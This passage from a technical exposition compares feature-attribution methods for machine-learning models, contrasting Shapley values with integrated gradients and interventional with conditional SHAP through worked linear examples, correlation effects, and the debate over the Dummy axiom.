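By linearity, the two methods also agree on any sum of such products, even with added curved terms that each involve a single feature. A regression with the terms x₁, x₂² and x₁·x₂ therefore gets the same attributions from both. Hama, Mase and Owen (2023), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, trace earlier cases of agreement to Guillermo Owen's work on games in 1972 and to Sundararajan and colleagues, and add a more general one. They use such agreement to approximate a version of the Shapley value whose exact computation grows exponentially with the number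 of features. The integrated-gradient calculation they use instead grows only in proportion to that number.

#### Where they part

The agreement fails when a feature enters an interaction nonlinearly, as x₂ does in x₁·x₂². Shapley values move each feature from 0 to its final value in one step. Each feature completes the product in one of the two orders, so each receives half the output. Integrated gradients raise both features gradually. At a fraction α of the way, the slope with respect to x₁ is α²·x₂², which averages x₂²/3 over the path. The slope with respect to x₂ is 2·α²·x₁·x₂, which averages 2·x₁·x₂/3. Multiplying these averages by x₁ and x₂ respectively gives one third of the output to x₁ and two thirds to x₂, which is one third for each factor in x₁·x₂·x₂.

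Sundararajan and Najmi explain the general relationship by splitting each feature's move into many small steps and treating each step as a separate player. As the steps shrink, nearly all random orders of them stay close to the diagonal, and if the model is smooth, the Shapley values of this larger game approach integrated gradients.

Subtracting the formulas that Feng and colleagues derive for x₁·x₂² shows how large the difference is for x₁:

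Baseline Shapley − integrated gradients = (x₁ − b₁)·(x₂ − b₂)² / 6

The difference for x₂ has the same size but the opposite sign. It grows with the cube of the distance from the baseline, so halving every distance divides it by eight. The two methods give almost the same attributions for inputs near the baseline, and differ more when the baseline is distant, as zero is for features that are never close to zero.

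Researchers have not settled which division is better. For min(x₁, x₂), integrated gradients credit everything to the smaller feature, which is the one that limits the output. Shapley values split the credit because neither feature raises the minimum alone. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these "somewhat subjective". (Sundararajan and Najmi later repeat the example with the input (5, 1) and print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, but the definition gives ½ and ½.)

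Integrated gradients and Shapley values each have a property that the other lacks. If a model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, integrated gradients are proportional to the feature values. In the cube example, their ratio is 5 to 1, like that of the inputs, while the ratio of the Shapley values is about 3.7 to 1. If a model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising the feature cannot lower its Shapley value, but it can lower its integrated gradients attribution. For example, in min(x₁, x₂) with x₂ = 3, raising x₁ from 1 to 4 increases the output from 1 to 3. The integrated gradients attribution of x₁ drops from 1 to 0, because x₂ is now the smaller feature, while the Shapley value of x₁ rises from ½ to 1½.

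### True functions and fitted networks

The theorem applies to the model being explained, and a model trained on additive data need not be additive itself. Feng and colleagues tested how much this matters. They generated 10,000 cases with independent features between −1 and 2. The target was a sum of five curved terms, including x₂³ and exp(−2·x₃), plus random noise. They fitted ReLU networks to these data and compared Baseline Shapley with integrated gradients at 100 random inputs, using the midpoint 0.5 as the baseline for each feature.

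The two methods agree exactly for the true function. For the fitted network, they differed a little on all five features, and least on x₄, whose term was 1/(1 + |x₄|). A ReLU network is made of flat pieces joined along creases, and most creases involve several features at once. When the network approximates a sum of curves, it therefore introduces many small interactions that are absent from the data. Feng and colleagues judged that the differences were not substantial.

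Their second function had eight features and four interactions: x₁·x₂, 0.5·x₃·x₄², 2·max(x₅, x₆) and 1.5·|x₇ + x₈|. The methods differ even on the true function, except for x₁ and x₂, whose interaction is a simple product. The formula above gives a difference of at most about 0.28 for x₃, which is less than the standard deviation of the noise in the data (0.5). In the fitted network, the methods also differed for x₁, and the differences for the other features were not much larger than on the true function.

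They conclude that the choice between the methods is mostly a matter of convenience, and they recommend Baseline Shapley because it also works for decision trees. But the evidence for small differences is thin, because it comes from two functions with independent features, explained from a baseline in the middle of the data. A baseline at the edge of the range would have doubled the largest distances from it, and so multiplied the largest difference for x₃ by eight.

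### From attributions back to the model

In an additive model, each SHAP value depends only on its own feature. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) points out that the converse is also true. The prediction always equals the average prediction plus the sum of the SHAP values, so if each SHAP value depends only on its own feature, the model is a sum of one-feature functions.

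The popular SHAP dependence plot shows one feature's SHAP values against the feature itself for many cases. People tend to read it as a curve of how the prediction responds to that feature. Günther and colleagues trained boosted decision trees on heart-disease records and looked at one patient together with the 50 most similar ones. The SHAP values for age rose with age, but when they varied only this patient's age, the predicted risk fell as age increased. In a model with interactions, changing age can also alter the SHAP values of other features, and the plot for age leaves those changes out. They then repeated the test with trees limited to one split each. Such a tree uses a single feature, so the sum of the trees is additive, and the plot matched the model's response exactly.

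Real models are rarely additive, so Günther and colleagues also prove an approximate version for interventional values. Take a region of similar inputs and, for each feature, measure how much its SHAP value still varies among inputs that share the same value of that feature. If this leftover variance is on average at most ε for every one of d features, there is an additive model whose mean squared difference from f in the region is at most

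d²·ε

The additive model's term for feature j is the average SHAP value of j at each value of xⱼ. The model's error is therefore the sum of d differences, one per feature, between the SHAP value and this average. Each difference has a mean square of at most ε. Squaring the sum gives d² pairwise products, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality each has a mean of at most ε, so the mean squared error is at most d²ε.

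With ten features and ε = 0.0001, each SHAP value typically differs from its own curve by at most 0.01, and the additive model's typical error is at most 0.1. The error reaches 0.1 only if all these differences rise and fall together. If they are uncorrelated, the mean squared error is at most d·ε, and the typical error is at most about 0.03.

They also prove a bound in the other direction. If f is everywhere within δ of an additive model, every SHAP value has a leftover variance of at most 4·δ². Each coalition's value then differs by at most δ between the two models, so each contribution, and hence each SHAP value, differs by at most 2·δ. The two models must be this close even on the artificial inputs that interventional SHAP creates by combining features from different cases. The two bounds are therefore not exact converses, since the first uses only the average error over a region.

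Occlusion can also be used to test for additivity, because its attributions add up to f(x) − f(b) at every input only if the model is additive. When an input differs from the baseline in just two features, occlusion counts their interaction twice, so the total is right only if the interaction is zero. Once all pairwise interactions are ruled out, the same reasoning applies to interactions among three features, and so on. Agreement between Shapley values and integrated gradients is weaker evidence of additivity, because the two methods also agree on products of features, which are not additive.

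Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, propose training an additive model on the same data and comparing its accuracy with the original model's, a check that requires no attributions. They argue, for conditional Shapley values, that if the additive model does as well, SHAP explanations are generally trustworthy for that dataset. They note that models with few or no interactions often reach the best known accuracy on tabular data, but they found a large accuracy gap in classifying photographs of birds.

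An additive model can match the original model's accuracy even when the original isn't additive. Bordt and von Luxburg compared four kinds of classifier on four small datasets and measured how strongly each relied on interactions. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the labels of the most similar training cases, tended to be less accurate than the additive model but had very strong interactions. It would pass a test that compares only accuracy, though its SHAP values would still mix the effects of many features. It would fail a stricter test that Enouen and Liu also mention, in which the additive model has to reproduce the original model's predictions.

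## How correlation splits the two Shapley values and breaks the agreement

None of the results so far depended on the correlation between x₁ and x₂ in the running example. Now suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the two features are jointly normal. At the input (5, 12), the interventional Shapley values are still 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, but the conditional values are 1 and 4. Both versions divide the same difference of 5, but they rank the features in opposite orders.

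### Absent features at their conditional means

For a linear model with dependent features, Aas and colleagues derive a simple form for the conditional value function. Each known feature contributes its weight times its value, and each absent feature contributes its weight times its mean among cases that share the known values:

v(S) = c + Σ over j in S of wⱼ·xⱼ + Σ over j not in S of wⱼ·E[Xⱼ | Xₛ = xₛ]

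The only change from the independent case is that conditional means replace ordinary ones. One can read v(S) as the model's output at a single input where each absent feature is set to a best guess, its conditional mean. An analyst who can calculate these means needs no simulation, though Aas and colleagues note that calculating them is not straightforward in general.

When feature i joins S, the expected output changes by

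v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = wᵢ·(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ | xₛ]) + Σ over j still absent of wⱼ·(E[Xⱼ | xₛ, xᵢ] − E[Xⱼ | xₛ])

The term with wᵢ is the effect of replacing the guess about feature i with its actual value. The sum is the effect of using xᵢ to update the guesses about the features that are still absent. With independent features, every guess is the feature's ordinary mean and knowing xᵢ doesn't change the others, so the sum is zero and the expression reduces to the closed form wᵢ·(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]).

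### The formula for two features

The two-feature case is short enough to solve completely. Let z₁ and z₂ be the distances of the features from their means, measured in standard deviations. In the running example, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 2, and the weights stay at 3 and 1 because both standard deviations are 1. If the features are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the expected value of z₂ given z₁ is ρ·z₁, and the expected value of z₁ given z₂ is ρ·z₂. Measured from the average prediction, the coalition values are

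v({1}) = w₁·z₁ + w₂·ρ·z₁

v({2}) = w₂·z₂ + w₁·ρ·z₂

v({1,2}) = w₁·z₁ + w₂·z₂

Averaging over the two orders gives

φ₁ = w₁·z₁ + ½·ρ·(w₂·z₁ − w₁·z₂)

φ₂ = w₂·z₂ − ½·ρ·(w₂·z₁ − w₁·z₂)

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the same formula. Each line adds a correction to the interventional value, which moves credit from one feature to the other without changing the total. Feature x₁ gains half of the contribution of x₂ predicted from x₁, and loses half of the contribution of x₁ predicted from x₂. With a correlation of 0.8, x₁ gains 0.4 and loses 2.4, so its attribution falls from 3 to 1.

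Working in the original units gives the same result. Among cases where x₁ is 5, x₂ averages 10.8, so v({1}) is 15 + 10.8 = 25.8. Among cases where x₂ is 12, x₁ averages 5.6, so v({2}) is 16.8 + 12 = 28.8, which is more than the final prediction of 27. Someone who knows only that x₂ is very high expects x₁ to be high as well, at 5.6. Learning that x₁ is 5 therefore lowers the expected prediction by 1.8, even though x₁ is above its mean and has a positive weight. If x₁ comes first, it raises the expected prediction by 3.8, from 22 to 25.8. These two changes average to 1. Feature x₂ adds 6.8 if it comes first and 1.2 if it comes second, which averages to 4.

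*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) splits a feature's Shapley value into a direct part and a dependent part, which is its effect through the features it helps to predict. In the running example, the direct part is 0.6 for x₁ and 1.6 for x₂, and the dependent part is 0.4 for x₁ and 2.4 for x₂. More than half of the credit for x₂ therefore comes from what it reveals about x₁. The direct part differs from the interventional value because it compares x₁ with its expected value given the features earlier in the ordering, while the interventional value always compares x₁ with its overall mean.

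The conditional values change steadily with the correlation:

| Correlation | Interventional: x₁, x₂ | Conditional: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 3, 2 | 5, 0 |
| 0 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| 0.2 | 3, 2 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 3, 2 | 1.75, 3.25 |
| 0.8 | 3, 2 | 1, 4 |

A correlation just above 0.2 reverses the ranking. At a correlation of −0.8, the attribution to x₂ is zero, although x₂ is two standard deviations above its mean and has a positive weight in the model.

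The size of the correction also depends on the input. It is zero whenever z₁ and z₂ are in the same ratio as the weights. At the input (7, 11), for example, both versions give 9 and 1 at every correlation, so the two versions can agree on one prediction and differ on another. If w₁ is zero, x₁ still receives ½·ρ·w₂·z₁, which is one of the main points that supporters of the two versions disagree about.

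### Which methods still agree

Interventional SHAP, integrated gradients and occlusion agree even when the features are correlated. With the means as the baseline, all three still give 3 and 2, because none of them uses the relationship between the features. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) proves that the mean baseline and the marginal distribution are equivalent for linear models, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) suggests the mean as a baseline for this reason.

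Methods that fill in absent features with conditional expectations no longer agree when features are correlated. Conditional occlusion replaces one feature of the complete input with its expected value given all the others, which measures what the feature contributes when it is added last. Another method measures what a feature contributes when it is added first, which is how far its value alone moves the expected prediction.

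| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-baseline integrated gradients, mean occlusion, interventional SHAP | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Conditional, feature added last | −1.8 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Conditional, feature added first | 3.8 | 6.8 | 10.6 |

With independent features, every row would contain 3 and 2. With a correlation of 0.8, even the sign of the attribution for x₁ depends on the method. Adding each feature first counts the information they share twice, so the total is too high, while adding each feature last leaves that information out, so the total is too low. Integrated gradients have no conditional row because they never treat a feature as absent.

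Comparing the sum of the occlusion values with the change in the prediction is therefore a valid test for additivity only when the baseline is fixed. With conditional occlusion, the sum here is −0.6 instead of 5, even though the model is fully additive.

### An interaction that is not in the model

In game theory, a game is additive if each player adds the same amount to every coalition. A linear model with independent features produces such a game. With correlated features it generally doesn't, because x₁ adds 3.8 to the empty coalition but −1.8 to the coalition that already contains x₂. The usual measure of interaction between two players is the value of the pair minus what each achieves alone:

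v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅) = 27 − 25.8 − 28.8 + 22 = −5.6

Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, give the general expression for the interaction between two standardised normal features, −ρ·(w₂·z₁ + w₁·z₂), which is zero when ρ is zero. The Shapley value splits any interaction between two features evenly, so each feature here receives what it adds when it comes first, minus 2.8. This gives 3.8 − 2.8 = 1 and 6.8 − 2.8 = 4.

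Enouen and Liu distinguish between redundant interactions, in which features carry overlapping information, and synergistic ones, in which features give more information together than separately. They classify an interaction as redundant if its term has a negative covariance with the prediction, and as synergistic if the covariance is positive. In the running example the covariance is −11.2, so the interaction is redundant. But correlation can also create synergy, even though the model is still additive. If the correlation is between −0.6 and 0, the covariance is positive. When x₁ is high, x₂ then tends to be low, so each feature partly hides the effect of the other, and knowing both gives more information than the sum of what each gives alone.

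Enouen and Liu prove that a Shapley value cannot show which kind of interaction it contains, or whether the interaction comes from the model or the data. They also prove that some additive models produce games with interactions once features are correlated.

One real example of redundancy is a dataset for predicting which of seven tree species covers a plot of land. Altitude and soil type are both informative but overlap, since some soils occur only at low altitudes and others only at high ones. An additive model reached 72.4% accuracy, a neural network 80.4%, and a model that allowed interactions among a few features 82.2%. Redundancy alone is unlikely to explain this gap. Correlated features would not make a well-fitted additive model less accurate if the true relationship were additive, so the true relationship probably includes interactions too.

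An additive model can be decomposed without interactions even when its features are dependent. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, point out that the usual formula, which builds interaction terms from conditional expectations, no longer isolates pure interactions when features depend on one another. They study a decomposition that instead requires each interaction term to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its features. For an additive model, this decomposition consists of the model's own terms, each shifted to average zero, with no interactions. Dividing it among the features therefore gives the interventional values. However, the theory requires the features to lie in a bounded box where every combination of values has a probability density above some positive minimum. This excludes normal distributions and any dataset with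 impossible combinations of values. Owen and Prieur had criticised earlier work on such decompositions for the same limitation.

### When the two versions coincide

For a linear model, the two Shapley values are equal when the features are mean independent, because the data affect v(S) only through the conditional means. The features can still be strongly dependent in other ways.

For example, suppose X₁ is standard normal and a fair coin toss decides whether X₂ equals X₁ or −X₁. Each feature determines the other's magnitude, but the other's sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the expected value of either feature given the other is zero. The interventional and conditional Shapley values are therefore equal for any linear model of these two features.

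Zero correlation is not enough. Let X₁ again be standard normal, but let X₂ be X₁² − 1. Their correlation is zero because high values of X₂ occur equally often with positive and negative values of X₁. Knowing X₁ nevertheless determines X₂ exactly, while knowing X₂ leaves the expected value of X₁ at zero. For the model 3·x₁ + x₂ at the input (2, 3), the prediction is 9 and the average prediction is 0. The coalition values are

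v({1}) = 3·2 + 3 = 9

v({2}) = 3·0 + 3 = 3

The interventional values are 6 and 3. The conditional values are 7.5 and 1.5, because half of the credit for x₂ moves to x₁, which determines x₂. *RelShap* (2026) finds the same transfer in a linear model where one feature is derived from another. Its method uses the known rule to compute the derived feature from its source but doesn't infer the source from the derived feature, so half of the derived feature's credit goes to the source.

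In the x₁² − 1 example, the correlation formula would give the wrong answer. Since ρ = 0, its correction is zero, so it would return 6 and 3. Rozenfeld states only the means, variances and correlation of the features, but the formula also requires the conditional means to be linear, which joint normality guarantees.

The conditional version of Linear SHAP can make the same mistake, because it assumes that the features are jointly normal and uses only their means and covariances. Given enough data from this example, it would estimate a correlation near zero and report values close to 6 and 3 as the conditional values. The problem cannot arise when the features really are jointly normal, because zero correlation then implies independence.

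### Additive models with curved terms

The same reasoning extends to any additive model. Each absent feature now contributes the conditional mean of its term:

v(S) = c + Σ over j in S of gⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ over j not in S of E[gⱼ(Xⱼ) | Xₛ = xₛ]

With two features, the conditional Shapley value of x₁ is

φ₁ = g₁(x₁) − E[g₁(X₁)] + ½·(E[g₂(X₂) | x₁] − E[g₂(X₂)]) − ½·(E[g₁(X₁) | x₂] − E[g₁(X₁)])

The first two terms are the interventional value. As in the linear case, the conditional value of x₁ adds half of the change in the expected contribution of x₂ when x₁ is known, and subtracts half of the change in the expected contribution of x₁ when x₂ is known. The last bracket makes the conditional value of x₁ depend on x₂, so a plot of it against x₁ no longer follows the curve g₁.

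The two versions coincide if knowing some features never changes the expected value of another feature's term. Mean independence of the features themselves no longer guarantees this; only full independence does, whatever the shape of the curves. In the coin example, knowing X₁ doesn't change the expected value of X₂, but it determines X₂² exactly. The model x₁ + x₂² predicts 6 at the input (2, 2) and 1 on average. The interventional values there are 2 and 3, while the conditional values are 3.5 and 1.5.

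Curved terms can also respond differently to the sign of a correlation. For two standardised normal features, the expected value of z₂² given z₁ is

1 + ρ²·(z₁² − 1)

If z₁ is 2, a correlation of either 0.8 or −0.8 raises the expected square from 1 to 2.92. For a linear term, reversing the sign of the correlation would reverse the sign of the change.

### Three or more features

The simulation by Chen and colleagues with weights 1, 2 and 3 also shows how credit spreads across more features. The features are standardised and normal, and the input is (1, 1, 1). They compared the cases where the features are independent, where only x₂ and x₃ are correlated, and where every pair is correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, the exact conditional values are as follows.

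| Correlated features | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| All pairs | 1.84 | 2 | 2.16 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that correlation splits the credit between the correlated features. When x₁ is independent of the other two features, its attribution stays at 1, and only the attributions of x₂ and x₃ move towards each other. When all three features are correlated, all three attributions move towards their average of 2.

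The attributions even out like this because of the chosen input, where every feature is one standard deviation above its mean. In the running example, x₂ is further from its mean than x₁ is, and the correlation raises x₂'s attribution above x₁'s.

Exact calculation takes a lot of computation because a feature's contribution now depends on which features came before it. With normal features, each coalition needs its own conditional means, which involve inverting the covariance matrix of the known features. Chen and colleagues put the total computation for M features at the order of M³·2^M, so each additional feature more than doubles it. But in Goldwasser and Hooker's formula, φⱼ = wᵀ·Dⱼ·(x − μ), the matrix Dⱼ depends only on the covariances, so one can calculate it once and reuse it for every prediction. *WeightedSHAP* (2022) derives a formula that needs less computation when features fall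 into separate groups with equal correlations inside each group. If the features aren't normal, the analyst must also estimate the conditional distributions. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests ways of doing this only on datasets with few enough features to evaluate every coalition.

### Explained variance

Correlation has a similar effect when the question is how much each feature contributes to the variance of a model's predictions over a whole dataset. Delbianco and Tohmé (2026), in *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution*, define the value of a set of features as the variance of the predictions when only those features vary and the others stay at a baseline. For a linear model, this is

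v(S) = Σ over i in S of wᵢ²·Var(Xᵢ) + Σ over pairs i, j in S of 2·wᵢ·wⱼ·Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)

Features interact only through the covariance terms, so correlation alone makes them complements or substitutes. If wᵢ·Xᵢ and wⱼ·Xⱼ tend to rise and fall together, the features are complements, because their joint variance is greater than the sum of their separate variances. If one term tends to rise when the other falls, the features are substitutes. The Shapley value of feature i is wᵢ·Cov(Xᵢ, f(X)).

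In the running example with a correlation of 0.8, x₁ alone produces a variance of 9 and x₂ alone produces 1, but together they produce 14.8. Splitting the extra 4.8 evenly gives Shapley values of 11.4 and 3.4. With a correlation of −0.8, the total variance is 5.2 and the Shapley values are 6.6 and −1.4. The value for x₂ is negative because its variation tends to cancel part of the variation from x₁.

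Delbianco and Tohmé also ask how much the credit could shift without giving any group of features less than the variance it produces alone. With a correlation of 0.8, x₁ could receive anything from 9 to 13.8, and its Shapley value is in the middle of this range. With uncorrelated features, only one value is possible. In a model of mobile-phone prices, they found that the usual ranking by average absolute SHAP value gave ratings, storage and battery, as a group, too little credit by this standard.

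Whether a correlation makes features complements or substitutes depends on how one treats the absent features. Owen and Prieur define the value of a set as the variance of the expected prediction given those features, which is the conditional counterpart. The two definitions give opposite results for the running example at a correlation of 0.8:

| Absent features | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Both | Shapley values |
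|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at a baseline | 9 | 1 | 14.8 | 11.4, 3.4 |
| Predicted from the known ones | 14.44 | 11.56 | 14.8 | 8.84, 5.96 |

Switching from a fixed baseline to conditional expectations changes the features from complements to substitutes, because either one alone then accounts for most of the variance. The switch raises the share credited to x₂ from 23% to 40%. Owen and Prieur's values cannot be negative, because knowing an additional feature cannot reduce the variance explained.

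*Feature Importance* (2023) compares this conditional value with LOCO, which measures how much worse predictions get when a feature is left out and only the rest are used. For a linear model, a feature's LOCO is its squared weight times the part of that feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. In the running example, this is 3.24 for x₁ and 0.36 for x₂. Either feature could supply the remaining 11.2 of the variance, so it is not counted in the LOCO of either.

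## The case for interventional values

With a correlation of 0.8, the running example has interventional attributions of 3 and 2 and conditional ones of 1 and 4. Researchers who favour interventional values argue that an attribution should describe what the model does with its inputs. The correlation between x₁ and x₂ is a fact about the data, and the model 3·x₁ + x₂ does not depend on it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend this position with an argument from causal inference. Sundararajan and Najmi object to conditional values because they give credit to features the model ignores.

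### Setting an input and observing a feature

Janzing and colleagues want to explain why a model's output for one input differs from its average output. A program computes the output from the inputs, so the inputs cause the output. The argument concerns only this causation inside the program. Causation in the world can run the other way. A disease causes symptoms, while a diagnostic model takes the symptoms as inputs and predicts the disease.

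They then distinguish a feature in the real world from the number that someone enters into the model. The two are normally the same, but they don't have to be. An applicant's income may be linked to their debts, perhaps through their age or occupation. The income and debt fields in a bank's program have no such link, so a clerk who types in a different income changes neither the applicant's debts nor the number in the debt field.

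To measure what the known features contribute, one therefore fixes those inputs at their values and leaves the other inputs alone. The others keep the joint distribution they have in the data. Judea Pearl's notation for causal inference writes "do" for setting a variable, as opposed to observing it, and in this notation the result is

E[ f(X) | do(Xₛ = xₛ) ] = E[ f(xₛ, Xᵣ) ]

The right-hand side is the interventional value function. The derivation doesn't require knowing how the features influence one another in the world, because changing one input of a program doesn't change the others.

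In the running example, setting x₁ to 5 makes the expected output 25, while observing that x₁ is 5 makes it 25.8. The extra 0.8 comes from the x₂ term, so Janzing and colleagues would attribute it to x₂, whereas the conditional value function attributes it to x₁.

This reverses the original justification of SHAP, which treated the unconditional expectation as an approximation to the conditional one. Janzing and colleagues argue that the unconditional expectation is the right quantity, and that more accurate estimates of the conditional expectation, such as those of Aas and colleagues, make the attributions worse. They say that earlier work by Datta, Sen and Zick implicitly contained the same ideas. Gnasso, whose method uses the conditional version, grants that the interventional one has "a principled causal reading".

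The most disputed premise is the separation between real-world features and model inputs. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) agree with setting the known features by intervention but reject the separation because they want explanations to reflect causes in the world.

Rozenfeld argues for the interventional version by analyzing the conditional one. With two features, the conditional values are the average of two causal accounts. If x₁ influences x₂, x₁ comes first and the attributions in the running example are 3.8 and 1.2. If x₂ influences x₁, they are −1.8 and 6.8. The averages are 1 and 4. Both accounts may be false, since a third variable could cause both features, and Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional version treats correlation as causation. This criticism applies only to people who read the attributions causally, not to those who treat v(S) as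 a best guess from partial information.

### The Dummy axiom

Sundararajan and Najmi's objection does not rely on causal theory. Their Dummy axiom requires zero attribution for every unused feature, meaning one whose value never changes the model's output, whatever values the other features have.

Interventional values satisfy this axiom. If the model doesn't use x₂, replacing a random value of x₂ with the input's own value doesn't change any output, so v(S ∪ {2}) = v(S) for every coalition S. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) proves that this holds for any distribution of the absent features that doesn't depend on the values of the known ones.

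Conditional values violate the axiom even in a model with a single linear term. Let f(x₁, x₂) = β₁·x₁, where the features are standardised and jointly normal with correlation ρ. Feature x₂ adds β₁·ρ·x₂ if it comes first, because it helps to predict x₁, and nothing if it comes second. The earlier formula for two features therefore becomes

φ₁ = β₁·x₁ − ½·ρ·β₁·x₂

φ₂ = ½·ρ·β₁·x₂

Suppose the model in the running example is reduced to its first term, 3·x₁. At the input (5, 12), the prediction is 15 and the average is 12. The interventional values are 3 and 0. With a correlation of 0.8, the conditional values are 0.6 and 2.4, so the unused feature x₂ receives four times as much credit as the only feature the model uses. If x₂ were 13 instead of 12, the conditional value of x₁ would be −0.6, even though x₁ has a positive weight and is above its average.

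Conditional attributions also depend on which unused features the analyst includes. If only x₁ is included when explaining 3·x₁, it receives 3. Including x₂ as well reduces this to 0.6, although the model is the same. As *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) points out, interventional values let the analyst leave out every feature that the model doesn't use, which also saves computation.

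Conditional values are linear in the model when the same features are included throughout. Sundararajan and Najmi present a related example as a failure of linearity, but they change which features are included. They explain two models separately, each with only the feature it uses, and then explain the sum of the models with both features. This change is the only reason the attributions for the two models don't add up to the attributions for their sum.

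#### Why Shapley's theorem still holds

The Dummy axiom resembles Shapley's null player property, but the axiom concerns the model f, while the property concerns the game v. Conditional values can therefore violate the axiom without violating the property. In the conditional game for 3·x₁, feature x₂ is not a null player, because knowing only that x₂ is 12 raises the expected prediction from 12 to 16.8. Shapley's rule correctly gives x₂ half of this 4.8, even though the model ignores it. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) calls the property Pointwise Null and the axiom Functional Null. Both versions of the Shapley value satisfy Pointwise Null, but only the interventional version satisfies Functional Null.

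The two are easy to confuse. Aas and colleagues explain that the null player property is desirable because a nonzero value for a feature with no influence on the prediction "would be very odd". Yet their conditional value function gives x₂ a value of 2.4 in the example above. This is consistent with their remark only if "influence" includes changing what someone with partial information would expect the model to predict.

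#### Consequences for audits

Sundararajan and Najmi describe a fairness review that forbids a model from using a certain feature. The model does not use it, but the feature still receives a large conditional attribution, so the reviewers wrongly conclude that the model does. They also fitted a linear model to the records of 442 diabetes patients using Lasso, a method that sets many weights to exactly zero. Only three of the ten features had nonzero weights, but the other seven still received nonzero conditional attributions.

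Merrick and Taly show how conditional values can hide a bias. In their example, a moving company's model recommends every man and no woman, regardless of how well they lift. Men make up 90% of the applicants, and all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.9. The conditional values give 0.05 each to sex and lifting ability, as if the model used both equally. The interventional values give 0.1 to sex and nothing to lifting ability.

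### Advantages on additive models

In an additive model, a feature's interventional value depends only on that feature, and when the feature changes, its interventional value changes by the same amount as the output. If x₁ rises from 5 to 6 in the running example, the output and the attribution of x₁ both rise by 3, and the attribution of x₂ stays at 2. With conditional values and a correlation of 0.8, the attribution of x₁ rises by 3.4 and the attribution of x₂ falls by 0.4.

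Conditional attributions can even move in the opposite direction to the output. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of the model 100·x₁ + x₂ with three equally likely inputs, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The table shows the attribution of x₂ when x₁ is 1.

| Value of x₂ | Output | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | −0.67 | 16.08 |
| 1 | 101 | 0.33 | −7.92 |

Raising x₂ from 0 to 1 increases the output and the interventional attribution by 1, but lowers the conditional attribution by 24. In these data x₂ is 0 only when x₁ is 1, so a low x₂ indicates a high output. Someone reading the conditional values could easily conclude that the model penalises high values of x₂.

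Sarpong and Commey consider interventional values the natural choice for debugging because they show how forcing a feature to its baseline value would change the prediction. In the running example, resetting x₁ to its mean of 4 lowers the prediction by 3, which is x₁'s interventional attribution. Its conditional attribution of 1 understates this effect.

The interventional version also needs less information about the data. For a linear model with twenty features, it requires only their twenty means. The conditional version requires those means and the 210 distinct entries of the covariance matrix, even if the features are jointly normal.

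Taking conditional expectations directly from the training rows can give badly misleading attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an input from the training data that shares none of its values with any other row, as often happens with continuous features. Any one of its values then identifies the row, so the feature that comes first receives the whole difference between the row's prediction and the average prediction. Averaged over all orders, every feature receives the same attribution regardless of its weight, which would be 2.5 each in the running example. Averaging over nearby rows avoids the problem, but in the diabetes data the attributions depended on how close a row had to be to count as nearby.

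Janzing and colleagues compared the two versions on linear models, using simulated data and measurements from smartphone sensors. They took the closed form, a feature's weight times its distance from the mean, as the correct attribution, and the interventional estimates came closer to it. But the closed form is the interventional value, so apart from estimation error the result was certain in advance. The experiments measure how much the two versions differ but provide no basis for choosing between them.

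Opponents of conditional values don't all agree on what to use instead. Sundararajan and Najmi favour a single baseline over a distribution, because a distribution can make attributions unequal even when two features play the same role in the model. Suppose the model is x₁ + x₂ and the features are independent, each equal to 1 or 2, but one is usually 1 and the other usually 2. At (2, 2), the feature that is usually 2 receives less credit. Janzing and colleagues don't consider this a flaw, since the value further from its mean contributes more to an unusual output. Sundararajan and Najmi also prove that Baseline Shapley is the only method that has Shapley's four properties, stated for the model instead of the game, is unaffected by changes of units, and never lowers a feature's attribution when the feature rises in a model that increases with it. Both Baseline Shapley and interventional values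 give zero to features the model doesn't use.

### When an unused feature carries information

The main reply to the Dummy axiom is that an unused feature may still help to predict the output, which can be worth knowing. Chen and colleagues give the example of a sensitive feature that developers have removed from a model. The model may still depend on it indirectly through correlated features, and a conditional attribution for the removed feature would reveal this. They also question whether the axiom is useful in biology, where researchers want to learn about genes. A fitted model may leave out a gene only because it already uses another with the same information.

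Supporters of the interventional version can accept all this but argue that such information belongs in a separate analysis of the data. Chen and colleagues, who recommend the conditional version for some purposes, acknowledge that a correlation analysis can also find substitutes for a sensitive feature. For the model 3·x₁, an auditor could find the correlation of 0.8 between x₂ and the predictions without computing any Shapley values. For genes, a researcher can fit a model that spreads its weights over correlated features, such as an Elastic Net regression, and explain it with interventional values. Chen and colleagues fitted and tuned such a model in seconds, while estimating the matrices for conditional values took six hours on a laptop.

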